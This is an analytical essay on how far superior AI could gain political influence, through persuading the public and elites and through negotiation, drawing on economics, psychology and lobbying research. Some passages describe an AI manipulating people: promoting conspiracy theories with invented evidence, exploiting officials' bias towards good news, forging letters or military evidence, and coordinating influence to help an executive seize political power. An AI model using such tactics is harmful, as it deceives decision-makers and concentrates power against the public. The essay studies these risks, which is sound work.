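The bound fails if the listener is wrong about how the source produces its evidence. Suppose the prosecutor secretly changes the test so that it incriminates 80% of innocent defendants, while the judge still believes the figure is three in seven. She now convicts 86 of every 100 defendants. She thinks each of those she convicts is 50% likely to be guilty, but the true figure is 35%. If the test incriminated everyone, she would convict everyone. Over many cases, she might notice that the test incriminates far more than the 60 in 100 she expected, but a minister who makes a decision only once has no record to check.

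People do seem to misjudge AI in this way. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, AI was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. The researchers chose which side it argued, so its position was not evidence of whether a theory was true. Since most of the theories were false, a well-informed listener should not have come to believe them more on average. Participants probably did because they trusted the AI as they would an honest adviser.

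The theory also assumes that the listener has already given some probability to every possibility. It sets no limit on a persuader who raises something the listener has never thought of, or who changes what the listener wants.

### What a rival persuader changes

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence lawyer to the trial. Alone, the defence would gather no evidence, and the judge would acquit everyone. When both sides compete, the judge learns the whole truth and convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. Each side can add information but cannot remove what the other has revealed, and as long as the judge is unsure, the side about to lose gains from another test.

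Competition works less well when the rivals want to hide the same thing. In another of their examples, both lawyers want to keep terrorists from learning how the CIA obtained a confession, so the judge may never learn the full truth. Two foreign companies selling AI to a ministry might argue about everything else while both avoid mentioning the risk of depending on foreign AI.

In a laboratory test that supports the theory, Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that a single persuader used noisy evidence much as predicted, and that two competing persuaders revealed more in total.

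A capability lead matters here because it can break the theory's assumption that each side can run any test without effort or expense. If only one side's AI can find and explain the important evidence, the judge is in almost the same position as if only the prosecutor had spoken. But the weaker side can be less eloquent as long as it brings out what the stronger side left out, and an AI system working for the listener could do the same.

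### Whether people are built to resist

Psychologists have a different reason to expect a ceiling. People who believed everything they heard would be so easy to exploit that they would do better not to listen at all. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) therefore argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that communication must have evolved together with ways of checking what others say. They compare this to a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide because everyone stays somewhat alert.

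Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to show the opposite. Participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then learned whether each was true. If something distracted them at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true, as though people believe a statement before checking it. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", this tendency disappeared.

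The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who worked on that paper, went further in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, arguing that people are too hard to influence, not too easy. On his account, humans started out more like chimpanzees, which generally ignore a person pointing to help them find something, and became more open to influence as they got better at judging what to accept. On this view, people who cannot tell whom to trust mostly stick to what they already believe. If so, a large volume of AI persuasion could make people harder to persuade.

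But Mercier also says that good arguments change minds easily, even when people feel sure of a wrong answer to a logic puzzle. AI systems seem to persuade mainly by supplying many arguments and factual claims, which is a kind of persuasion that vigilance allows. Vigilance would still protect people if they could tell good arguments from bad ones, but in a short conversation they often can't, because nobody can check dozens of claims in 15 minutes. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that others have exaggerated human gullibility, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

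Some of the cues people use to decide what to believe may also mislead them about AI. Mercier gives the example of gazelles that leap on the spot in front of predators. The leap is a believable sign of fitness because a sick gazelle could not do it. Similarly, a long, careful answer from a person is believable because it takes effort, but an AI can write one with almost no effort. People may learn to discount such answers, but that takes time.

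Another argument for a ceiling is that evolution has already pushed human persuasion close to its limit. Being persuasive has helped people survive and reproduce for as long as they have talked, whereas proving theorems has not. This suggests AI will surpass humans later in persuasion than in mathematics. But evolution has been improving running for far longer than talking, and cars are still faster than cheetahs. Evolution could only improve persuaders with one voice and one brain, and an AI may not have those limits.

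AI tied with expert debaters when it argued at their length and pace. This fits a narrower version of the argument that persuasion has a ceiling, in which human argument may be close to its limit at human speed, but that limit does not apply to machines.

### Diminishing returns in experiments

Larger models are only slightly more persuasive when they can send just one short message. For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on American policy issues, and tested the messages on 25,982 people in spring 2024. A model of average size moved attitudes by 5.8 points. Their estimate implies that a model ten times larger would move them 2.9 points more. Even so, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has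 learned) was about as persuasive as the leading models of the time.

The estimated gain in persuasiveness from larger models depends on which curve is fitted to the data. On the best-fitting curve, which flattens out, a model ten times larger than the largest in the study would gain less than one point, and one a hundred times larger would gain 1.25 points. A power law flattens more slowly and allows a gain of up to five points. It was only slightly worse at predicting the results of models left out of the fit, with an average error of 1.51 compared with 1.40. The data are therefore consistent with a nearby ceiling but do not establish one.

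The larger models seem to have done better mainly because they wrote coherently, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for this, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The leading models already had full marks on these basics, so they could not become more persuasive by improving on them. This leaves open whether a future model could be more persuasive through a skill that none of the 24 models tested had.

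Such a skill may exist, since the persuasiveness of individual messages varied with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, even after accounting for the issue and the model. An AI that could predict which message would work might gain more from doing so than from a tenfold increase in size. But some of that variation must come from incoherent messages by small models, and the reward model in the later conversation experiments had difficulty picking the most persuasive drafts from commercial models.

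Human persuaders also differ less in skill than one might expect. In the expert study, coached debaters moved listeners only about twice as far as random laypeople, whereas a world chess champion would beat a random opponent almost every time. Sceptics conclude that persuasion may be more like noughts and crosses, where skill soon stops helping. The comparison with chess is a little unfair, because chess players face each other and the persuaders in the study had no opponent. The human range also cannot be the ceiling, because AI went beyond it.

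Lasting change may have a lower ceiling. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects that after someone talks with an AI, the influences that first led them to a belief will pull them back towards it. This would help explain why most of the effect fades within months. This explanation is less reassuring about an assistant that people use every day, because the assistant could become one of those influences.

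### Persuading people with good deals

Even if manipulation has a low ceiling, honest persuasion might not. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that benefits them and prove that it does. A very capable AI could be superhuman at finding actions that are good for both the listener and the AI's owner. Binder therefore sees honest persuasion as a lower bound on what AI could achieve, and expects that bound to be well above human ability.

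The model for this is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate. When Johnson became Democratic leader, the post carried almost no formal authority, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. He treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to swap until more of them had the seats they wanted. He also traded votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they knew he could get them what they wanted and might stop if they displeased him.

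Binder's argument is compatible with the bound on rational persuasion because the bound applies to a particular proposal. Suppose a minister will sign a deal only if at least 90% sure of benefiting from it, and each of 500 possible deals has a 1% chance of being beneficial. For any deal chosen in advance, the best persuader would succeed about 1% of the time. But around five of the 500 deals would benefit the minister, and an AI that can find one and prove its value will get the minister to sign.

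But much of what Johnson did was bargaining, and his position as leader let him arrange the trades. An AI with no office and nothing to offer would have less to bargain with, although a rich owner could supply the resources. An AI also can't find an acceptable deal where none exists. If a foreign state wanted control of a country's army, for example, there might be no deal that benefited that country's ministers. Binder's lower bound is therefore probably high for everyday favours and much lower for the concessions that matter most.

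Many small favours could still add up to a dangerous amount of power. For example, an AI could offer each of 100 legislators a deal worth 10 units to that legislator. Each accepted deal also strengthens the AI's owner, which leaves every legislator 0.2 units worse off. Anyone who refuses gives up 10 units to avoid losing 0.2, so everyone accepts, and each legislator ends up 10 units worse off than if all had refused. Binder notes that competing AIs might offer people better terms, but doubts that they would stay evenly matched, because a slightly better dealmaker could use its gains to find even better deals.

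### A slight advantage or an extreme one

Some people expect that an AI vastly better than humans at persuasion could win over almost anyone, because individuals may be easier to exploit than crowds. A speech has to suit everyone who hears it, whereas an AI that knew one person well could target that person's inconsistencies and fears.

Tailoring messages to individual readers has so far added little to their persuasiveness. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) found that messages GPT-4 adapted to each reader were not detectably more persuasive than untargeted ones. But in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts stress that this may be a lower limit on what tailoring can do. Some people have become so attached to chatbots that they have damaged their own lives. These people may be unusually vulnerable. If so, this kind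 of influence is more useful to an actor that needs any hundred followers than to one that needs to win over a particular finance minister.

A slight advantage in persuasion could be enough to gain political influence if an actor used it everywhere. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a legislature of 100, and each member independently has a 48% chance of supporting it. If persuasion raises each member's chance to 53%, the bill's chance of passing rises from about 31% to about 69%. The gain is this large only because the members decide separately. If they all followed one party leader, raising the leader's chance of support from 48% to 53% would raise the bill's chance by only five percentage points.

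The main objection to both views is that many capable people already compete for power and respond to one another. Rivals copy a successful method, and its targets learn to recognise it. Believers in strong AI persuasion point to Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler, who overcame such competition. These cases show that individuals can gain enormous power, but not that they can do so reliably, since we mostly don't hear about the equally ambitious people who failed. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity. An AI could back many politicians and wait for a crisis to favour one of them, but that would be a slow route to influence.

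### Evidence that would settle the question

An experiment that followed the same people for a year could distinguish between several of these views. Older and newer AI models would argue for both true and false claims, and participants would know who owned the AI and that the owner had chosen which side it argued.

| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Argument is near its limit at human pace | With length and speed fixed, newer models do no better than older ones |
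| Vigilance protects people | Newer models become more persuasive about true claims but not false ones |
| Individuals are exploitable | The effect keeps growing as the AI learns more about each person |
| Honest deals set a high lower bound | The AI persuades far more people when it can choose what to propose |
| People adapt | The same model's effect shrinks over the year |

The closest existing evidence counts against the idea that vigilance protects people. Three of the four newer models that Costello and colleagues tested promoted conspiracy theories more effectively than GPT-4o had. But the newer models were explicitly allowed to invent evidence, and participants did not know that the AI had been instructed to promote the theory. The result could be very different if participants were told this.

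An experiment cannot show whether a slight advantage lasts when rivals compete for power. Researchers would have to check whether the parties or states with the best AI win more often than comparable rivals, and whether they still do after those rivals have had time to copy their methods.

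## Persuading the few people who decide

An actor that cannot persuade a whole electorate may need to persuade only a few people. A bill needs only a bare majority of legislators to pass, and many government contracts need only a minister's signature. The elite are the few leaders, officials, legislators and executives whose decisions settle a policy.

Targeting decision-makers could also avoid two problems that weaken AI persuasion among the public. Most voters ignore a campaign's text messages, but a minister who works with an AI assistant spends hours with it in private. Persuasion can also fade, but a minister only has to stay convinced until signing the contract, which binds the country even if the minister later has second thoughts.

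But elites have protections that most voters lack. A finance minister considering a foreign company's proposal has staff who check the figures, rival advisers who have reason to look for flaws, and often years of experience with the subject. Even a convinced minister may be unable to act if the cabinet, the party or the voters object.

### Experiments on politicians and officials

The best evidence that information alone can change a policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were using such letters. Attending raised that share by about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 21.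 This is a persuasion rate of about 15%, higher than the rate for Fox News.

The conditions were unusually good, however. The mayors already wanted more revenue, the letters were cheap, and few people had a reason to oppose them. The mayors' own national association hosted the session with researchers from Columbia and Harvard, yet only 38% of those invited came. An actor seeking political influence would usually be asking for a bigger concession from people who trusted it less.

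In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, to estimate the effect of an early-childhood programme, then offered them the results of a real study. On average, officials gave up lottery tickets worth roughly $36 to see the results. Those who saw them shifted their estimates about 30% of the way towards the study's, but about a quarter of officials did not change their estimates.

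Officials may also start with firmer views than they should. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) describes workshops run by two development banks, where officials, aid workers and researchers predicted the effects of development programmes. The officials expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain of their predictions, despite knowing less about the programmes. When participants then saw evidence, they gave more weight to good news than to bad, and too little weight to how precise a result was. These biases could lead someone to expect almost 10% more from a programme than a rational person with the same starting beliefs would.

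An AI could exploit the bias towards good news by presenting encouraging but imprecise studies of whatever its owner was selling. That bias may not be universal, though, since Hjort and colleagues found little sign of it in Brazil.

Many of the officials at the workshops were programme officers and mid-level staff. Vivalt and Coville note that more senior people often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from such staff. Persuading the staff who protect a minister from bad arguments can therefore influence the minister too.

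### Why the messenger matters

The same information can work or fail depending on who delivers it. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested this in the legislature of a southern US state. A campaigner for veterans briefed some legislators on veterans' bills, and a staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave others the same information. Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the bills when nobody had briefed them, 13.5% after a briefing from the campaigner and 26.7% after one from the staffer. The campaigner met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, so lack of access does not explain his failure. But the staffer's apparent advantage was partly due to luck in which bills each person presented, and after adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated the staffer's effect at only 4 percentage points.

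In three further experiments, a college's lobbyist and the head of a trade association sent legislators in a north-eastern state information about education funding, with no detectable effect. These results are less informative because the experiments measured only whether legislators tweeted their support, which at most 3.4% of any group did.

Camp and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not persuade legislators, although calls from constituents may have. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbying legislators' staff worked over dinner but not in the capitol building.

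Officials also give great weight to local knowledge. In the survey experiment reported in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) found that policymakers would accept a programme with a 5.4-point smaller effect on school enrolment if a local expert recommended it. Most programmes raise enrolment by less than that. A foreign AI might lack a local expert's standing however much it knew about schools, so it might do better to persuade the local expert first.

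Legislators also care what their own voters want, but often do not know. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals. They then sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. Coppock tested whether they also influenced their colleagues, but concluded in a correction that the experiment was too small to detect such an effect.

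Foreign-policy elites misjudge the public too. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 members of this elite with surveys of 13,687 other Americans, and found that the elite thought the public more isolationist than it was. An actor could therefore influence decisions by telling politicians the truth about public opinion, but only where the truth helped its cause. Forged letters from constituents could also influence decisions until somebody checked them.

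### Whether AI's results with the public carry over

A brief search turned up no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI tried to persuade officials, experts or executives. Most experiments on AI persuasion have used ordinary people recruited online. For example, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 12,988 members of an online panel, in which models from four companies argued about the minimum wage or university fees for illegal immigrants.

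These results are a better guide to elites if elites respond to messages much as other people do. Kertzer (2022) collected experiments run on both groups and found that the effects clearly differed in only 19 of 162 comparisons. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that most of the treatments had affected neither group. Of the 28 treatments that clearly affected the public, 12 (43%) had a different effect on elites.

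The 43% figure is probably too high. It is based on treatments selected because they clearly moved the public, and chance tends to inflate the measured effects of treatments selected this way, which exaggerates the gap between the public and elites. The figure also includes differences in both directions, so it is not evidence that elites are harder to persuade.

How easily AI can persuade decision-makers may depend more on how much they already know about the subject than on whether they belong to an elite. AI seems to persuade largely by supplying information, and campaigns are least effective with voters who already have plenty. A minister who has worked on pensions for 20 years has heard most of the arguments about them, but might be much easier to persuade about a new subject, such as AI regulation.

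### What lobbying achieves

Lobbyists try to persuade elites for a living, and money does not reliably bring them success. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) examined 98 issues in Washington. According to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, the researchers followed 2,221 major players for four years and interviewed more than 300 people. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

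Lobbying may still be effective despite this finding, because opposing lobbyists could be cancelling each other out, as rival election campaigns partly do. The Progressive Policy Institute reads the book roughly this way, and considers a 40% success rate high for Washington. Resources are also a poor measure of skill, so the study cannot show what a much better lobbyist would achieve with the same budget.

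The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the book with research by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted policy much better than public opinion did. Both findings could be right, since existing policy often suits powerful groups already, and they get what they want whenever nothing changes. Lobbyists may also concentrate on legislators who are already inclined to agree. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) finds that conservative groups mostly lobby legislators from conservative districts, and estimates that lobbying has modest effects on votes.

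Persuading elites is more promising for an actor that wants to stop something than for one that wants to change something, because the status quo has an advantage. If a company with the most capable AI wanted a foreign parliament to leave it unregulated, creating delay and doubt would be enough. Persuading the parliament to hand over the country's health records would be much harder.

### Advisers whom leaders overrule

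Governments already employ people who know far more than the leaders they advise, but those people do not run the country. Leaders play advisers off against one another, overrule them, and discount those who seem to exaggerate the threats in their own field. In October 1962, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff urged John F. Kennedy to attack the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but he chose the blockade that other advisers favoured. An AI that was only a more knowledgeable adviser might likewise win some arguments and lose others.

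The analogy has limits, because overruled advisers can still be influential. Kennedy, for example, chose among options that advisers had prepared. It is unclear how often leaders ignore expert advice. According to the summary of VoxDev's podcast *Development dialogues*, policymakers are relying less on expertise as populists take power, but that is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement.

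An AI would differ from human advisers in at least three ways. It would be available at any hour, including ten minutes before a meeting when no expert can be reached. It could cover tax law, military logistics and coalition politics in one conversation, where a minister would otherwise hear from several specialists who disagree. It could also remember everything the minister had told it and which arguments had persuaded them.

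An AI could also advise many people at once. Alex Kastner, a contributor to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has written a story in which an AI helps a company's chief executive rise to political power. Kastner tentatively thinks the AI might manage this without superhuman political skill if it matched the best human politicians, knew what every actor wanted and influenced all of them in a coordinated way. Such coordination is a serious objection to the adviser analogy, because leaders can play advisers off against one another only if the advisers are independent. If the minister, the minister's staff and the opposition all consulted the same system, a second opinion might repeat the first. However, Kastner's chief executive starts out with power and prestige that an outsider would lack.

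Better advice would remove only some of the obstacles to action. A World Bank (2025) presentation on evidence in policymaking lists three requirements: having evidence, being able to interpret it, and being willing and able to act on it. An AI could help with the first two. VoxDev's *Training policymakers in econometrics* reports that training deputy ministers in Pakistan to understand causal evidence made them more responsive to it, so interpretation is an obstacle. But an AI cannot make a policy popular in a minister's district or control how the minister's party votes, and the minister will still lose office if the policy fails.

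### Three undecided votes

Suppose a bill to move a country's tax records onto a foreign company's servers needs 51 of 100 votes. Forty-nine legislators support it, 48 oppose it and three are undecided, so it passes if at least two of the three vote for it. If each of them independently has a probability p of doing so, the chance that the bill passes is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers exactly two votes in favour, and the second covers three. The table uses a 45% starting chance that each undecided legislator votes for the bill. It also uses the 15% persuasion rate from the study of Brazilian mayors, though that rate is probably too high for a controversial bill.

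| Situation | Chance that each votes for it | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody lobbies them | 45% | 43% |
| The company's AI briefs all three and persuades 15% of those who would have voted against | 53% | 55% |
| Each accepts the briefing with a 38% chance, as the mayors did | 48% | 47% |
| All three hear the AI, then an opponent who persuades 15% of those who would have voted for the bill | 45% | 43% |
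| The same, but the AI persuades 30% | 52% | 53% |

Persuading two people can decide whether the bill passes, while no campaign aimed at the public could decide it by persuading so few. Even against an active opponent, an AI that persuades twice as well raises the bill's chances by ten percentage points. But an equally good opponent cancels the whole gain, and so would a competent one whom the company's AI could not out-argue.

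How to persuade the three undecided legislators depends largely on why they are undecided. If they have not studied the bill, a good briefing may be enough. If their party supports it and their voters oppose it, they may understand the bill well and still be unable to decide. The company could then show them a survey in which their voters approve of the bill, if it can find one. The government could also offer one of them a new hospital for the district, which may be more persuasive than any argument.

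Some of the other 97 votes could change too. Once everyone knows the result is close, opponents will look for a supporter they can persuade to switch. If they succeed, the bill needs all three undecided legislators, and its chance of passing after an unanswered AI briefing falls from 55% to 15%. The company would therefore have to keep all 49 supporters on its side while it tried to persuade the three undecided legislators.

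## How much negotiating skill is worth against power and resolve

An actor with superior AI might gain more by bargaining than by persuading, and could in principle win better terms in every trade agreement and border dispute. How much better depends on how much negotiating skill can affect the outcome.

### What there is to bargain over

Suppose two states could earn $100 million a year between them by sharing a port. Without an agreement, state A would earn $20 million from a small harbour of its own, and state B would earn $60 million by shipping through a third country. These are their outside options. An agreement is worth $20 million more than the two outside options combined, and this surplus is all they have to bargain over, since neither will accept less than it could get alone. If S is the total value of the agreement, dA and dB are the outside options and α is A's share of the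 surplus, A receives:

xA = dA + α(S − dA − dB)

| Situation | A receives ($ million) |
|---|---|
| The two sides split the surplus equally (α = 0.5) | 30 |
| A's negotiators win 90% of the surplus | 38 |
| A's negotiators win all of it | 40 |
| Equal split, but A's outside option is $20 million better | 40 |
| Equal split, but B's outside option is $20 million worse | 40 |

No negotiator can get A more than $40 million while B can earn $60 million elsewhere. In the last two rows, A gets the same $40 million with no extra skill. In one, A's own option improves to $40 million, so the surplus disappears and A no longer needs the port. In the other, B's option gets worse, which doubles both the surplus and the value of winning a larger share of it.

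An AI lead could also change the outside options, for example if A offered B access to its AI systems and threatened to withdraw it. But a mediocre diplomat could make the same offer, so the influence would come from owning the AI rather than from its negotiating skill.

Winning 90% of the surplus may also be unrealistic. In experiments where one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or refuse, the second person often refuses offers they consider unfair, even though they then get nothing. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found a similar bias against unequal offers when the two sides could make counter-offers. A government might be more willing than a laboratory volunteer to accept an unequal deal, but its voters might not be.

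### Why patience matters

The formula does not explain what determines α. Economists long attributed it to a vague "bargaining ability", according to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989). *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) showed that patience alone could settle the division between two equally rational players.

The players take turns to propose how to divide a pie, and each round of delay makes any share worth less to them. Player 1 keeps a fraction d1 of a share's value when agreement comes one round later, and player 2 keeps d2. Let x be the share player 1 takes when proposing, and y the share player 2 takes when proposing. Player 1 has to offer only what player 2 would get by waiting a round, so 1 − x = d2 × y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d1 × x. Together these give:

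x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1d2)

If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 5% for both players, player 1 gets 51%, slightly more than half because they go first. If delay reduces the value by 10% for player 2 and still 5% for player 1, player 1 gets 69%.

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of Margaret Thatcher's government, which had the Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before confronting the miners' union. Muthoo also expects poor countries to get worse trade deals than rich ones because they need an agreement sooner. An AI negotiator can wait indefinitely, but this does not help a finance minister who needs the money before an election. The AI might still help a government forecast which side will run out of time first.

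Outside options may matter less than the port example suggests. Binmore and colleagues show that when players can take turns making offers indefinitely, a threat to leave is credible only if leaving would pay more than staying. Under these rules, two equally patient states would normally split the port's $100 million equally, but B can get $60 million elsewhere, so B gets $60 million and A gets $40 million. A gains nothing if its own option improves from $20 million to $40 million. The original formula fits better when talks might collapse for reasons that neither side controls. Neither model measures how much real negotiators differ in skill. Rubinstein's players are fully rational, so none can out-negotiate another.

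### When the alternative is war

In disputes between states, the outside option is sometimes a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states that disagree about how to divide something, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs the two sides cA and cB, measured as fractions of what the territory is worth to them. Fighting is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Both prefer a peaceful deal if A's share lies between:

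p − cA and p + cB

With p = 0.7, cA = 0.1 and cB = 0.15, the range runs from 0.6 to 0.85. A skilled negotiator can raise A's share within that range, but a change in military power shifts the range. If p, A's chance of winning, fell to 0.4, the range would run from 0.3 to 0.55, and even the best negotiator would get A less than the worst one would have before.

Resolve also moves the range, because Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes. If the territory mattered so much to B that the same casualties counted for only 0.05, A could get at most 0.75.

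The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as the damage war would do to the two of them combined, so skill can matter most where that damage would far exceed the value of the issue. If each side had an even chance of winning and war would do each of them damage equal to 0.4 of the issue's value, the range would run from 0.1 to 0.9 of that value. Most disputes between states are of this kind, which is a good reason to take AI negotiators seriously. But allies who disagree about tariffs do not seriously consider war. Their alternative is no agreement, which may leave a much smaller surplus to argue over.

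### Reading the other side's resolve

In both models, skill is worth more when the two sides do not know each other's limits. Suppose that in the territorial dispute A knows everything except B's costs, which are equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.05. B will accept a demand for 0.75 in either case, but will accept 0.85 only if its costs are high. If A demands 0.85, it has an even chance of getting that share or a war worth 0.6, for an average of 0.725, so it does better to demand 0.75. If A could tell whether B's costs were high or low, it would demand 0.85 when they were high and 0.75 when they were low, and would average 0.80.

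This knowledge is worth as much to A as a five-point increase in its chance of winning a war. An AI that could estimate a government's resolve from its budgets, troop movements and internal politics could therefore be valuable without saying anything persuasive.

It is harder to gain by misleading the other side about one's own resolve. B wants to seem ready to fight whether or not it is, and A knows this. Fearon shows that if B risks nothing by making an announcement, a rational A will generally make the same demand whatever B says. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that he expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

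More eloquence would probably not have helped, because a bluffing Russia could have been just as eloquent. To be believed, a state has to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops or making a public promise that would hurt its leaders if they broke it. An AI could help choose the signal but could not remove the risk or sacrifice involved, because a less determined state would then be willing to send the same signal. Real leaders are not perfectly rational, so an AI might still fool some of them, especially if it could forge evidence of military preparations.

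### Commitment and linked issues

The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that cleverness was much of an advantage in bargaining. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person and will lose $5,000 by paying more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to the buyer. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather have $16,000 than no sale, the buyer gets the house for $16,000 without having to argue for that price.

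Governments also commit themselves when they promise voters not to give way, or send negotiators whose instructions only an absent legislature can change. Schelling adds that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as a truly stubborn one. If that is right, a reputation for having the cleverest AI could be a small handicap, because the other side would expect the AI to find a way out of any commitment.

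A government could also commit itself by handing the talks to an AI with fixed instructions, but a very simple program could do this, so a capability lead would add little. The other side would also have to believe that the government could not overrule the software. Binmore and colleagues are generally sceptical that negotiators can bind themselves credibly, and Muthoo points out that if both sides succeed, their commitments may be incompatible and prevent an agreement.

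AI may help more when a negotiation covers many issues. Suppose A values a rail route at 70 and fishing rights at 30, while B values the route at 30 and the rights at 70. If they split each issue equally, both get 50. If A takes the route and B takes the fishing rights, both get 70. This exchange is easy to see with two issues, but an agreement with hundreds of clauses could contain many that are hard to spot, and an AI might find more of them than a team of officials could. Mutually beneficial deals like these are also what could make honest persuasion so effective.

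Such exchanges do not give A power over B, since B gains just as much. Domestic politics also limits what governments can trade. Fearon notes that the Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in theory have alternated as king, but that would have broken so many conventions that no government could have accepted it.

### Why strong states' threats often fail

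*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) provides the best statistical evidence on power in bargaining. Its dataset contains 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something, for example by giving up land, and threatened force if the target refused. Targets complied in full in 41% of cases. Stronger challengers succeeded less often than weaker ones, the opposite of what we would expect if military power settled such disputes.

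| Challenger | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Mobilised or displayed its forces | 162 | 50% |
| Did not | 48 | 12.5% |

These simple comparisons do not adjust for other differences between the cases. They also do not show that power is useless, because powerful states may ask for more. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* argues that stronger states are tempted to make larger demands, which are more likely to fail. A state that wins 36% of large demands may gain more than one that wins 60% of small ones.

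Joseph Stalin's negotiations with Finland in 1939 fit this explanation. Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and a new border to protect Leningrad, and he hardly reduced these demands because he did not expect the Finns to resist Soviet power. His negotiators tried to find Finland's limits by pointing to a map and asking about one island after another, but the Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, although Finland eventually gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded.

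Weak states may also resist because they fear further demands. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, suggests that a target worries about acquiring a reputation for giving in. A strong challenger could win the target over by demanding less or offering a payment, but tends to underestimate how much it would have to concede. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so.

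If misjudgement is a large part of the problem, better AI could help strong states use the power they already have. An AI adviser that told Stalin what the Finns would accept might have helped him more than several extra divisions, if he had listened to it. But an AI lead would make the leading state's assurances harder to believe if the target expected that state to become much stronger every year, because a small concession now might look like the first of many.

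The final rows of the table are the closest these data come to showing what verbal threats achieve on their own. Of the 48 threats that challengers made without mobilising or displaying their forces, only six succeeded. Challengers who mobilised probably cared more about the issue, so part of the difference in success may come from resolve rather than the display itself. The data also exclude negotiations in which nobody threatened force, and skilled diplomacy may achieve more there.

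### How weak states win

Resolve can outweigh military strength even once a war has begun. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, argues that France lost in Algeria and the United States lost in Vietnam, despite their overwhelming conventional superiority, because neither country's survival was at stake. Each war had to compete with the government's other goals, and opposition at home grew when victory did not come quickly. Stronger sides have still won about 70% of such unequal wars since 1800, so resolve only sometimes makes up for weakness.

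Weak states can also do well without a war. In *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation*, Habeeb (1988) argues that how much military strength matters in a negotiation depends on how committed each side is to a settlement, how far it can control the outcome on its own, and what alternatives it has to continuing the talks.

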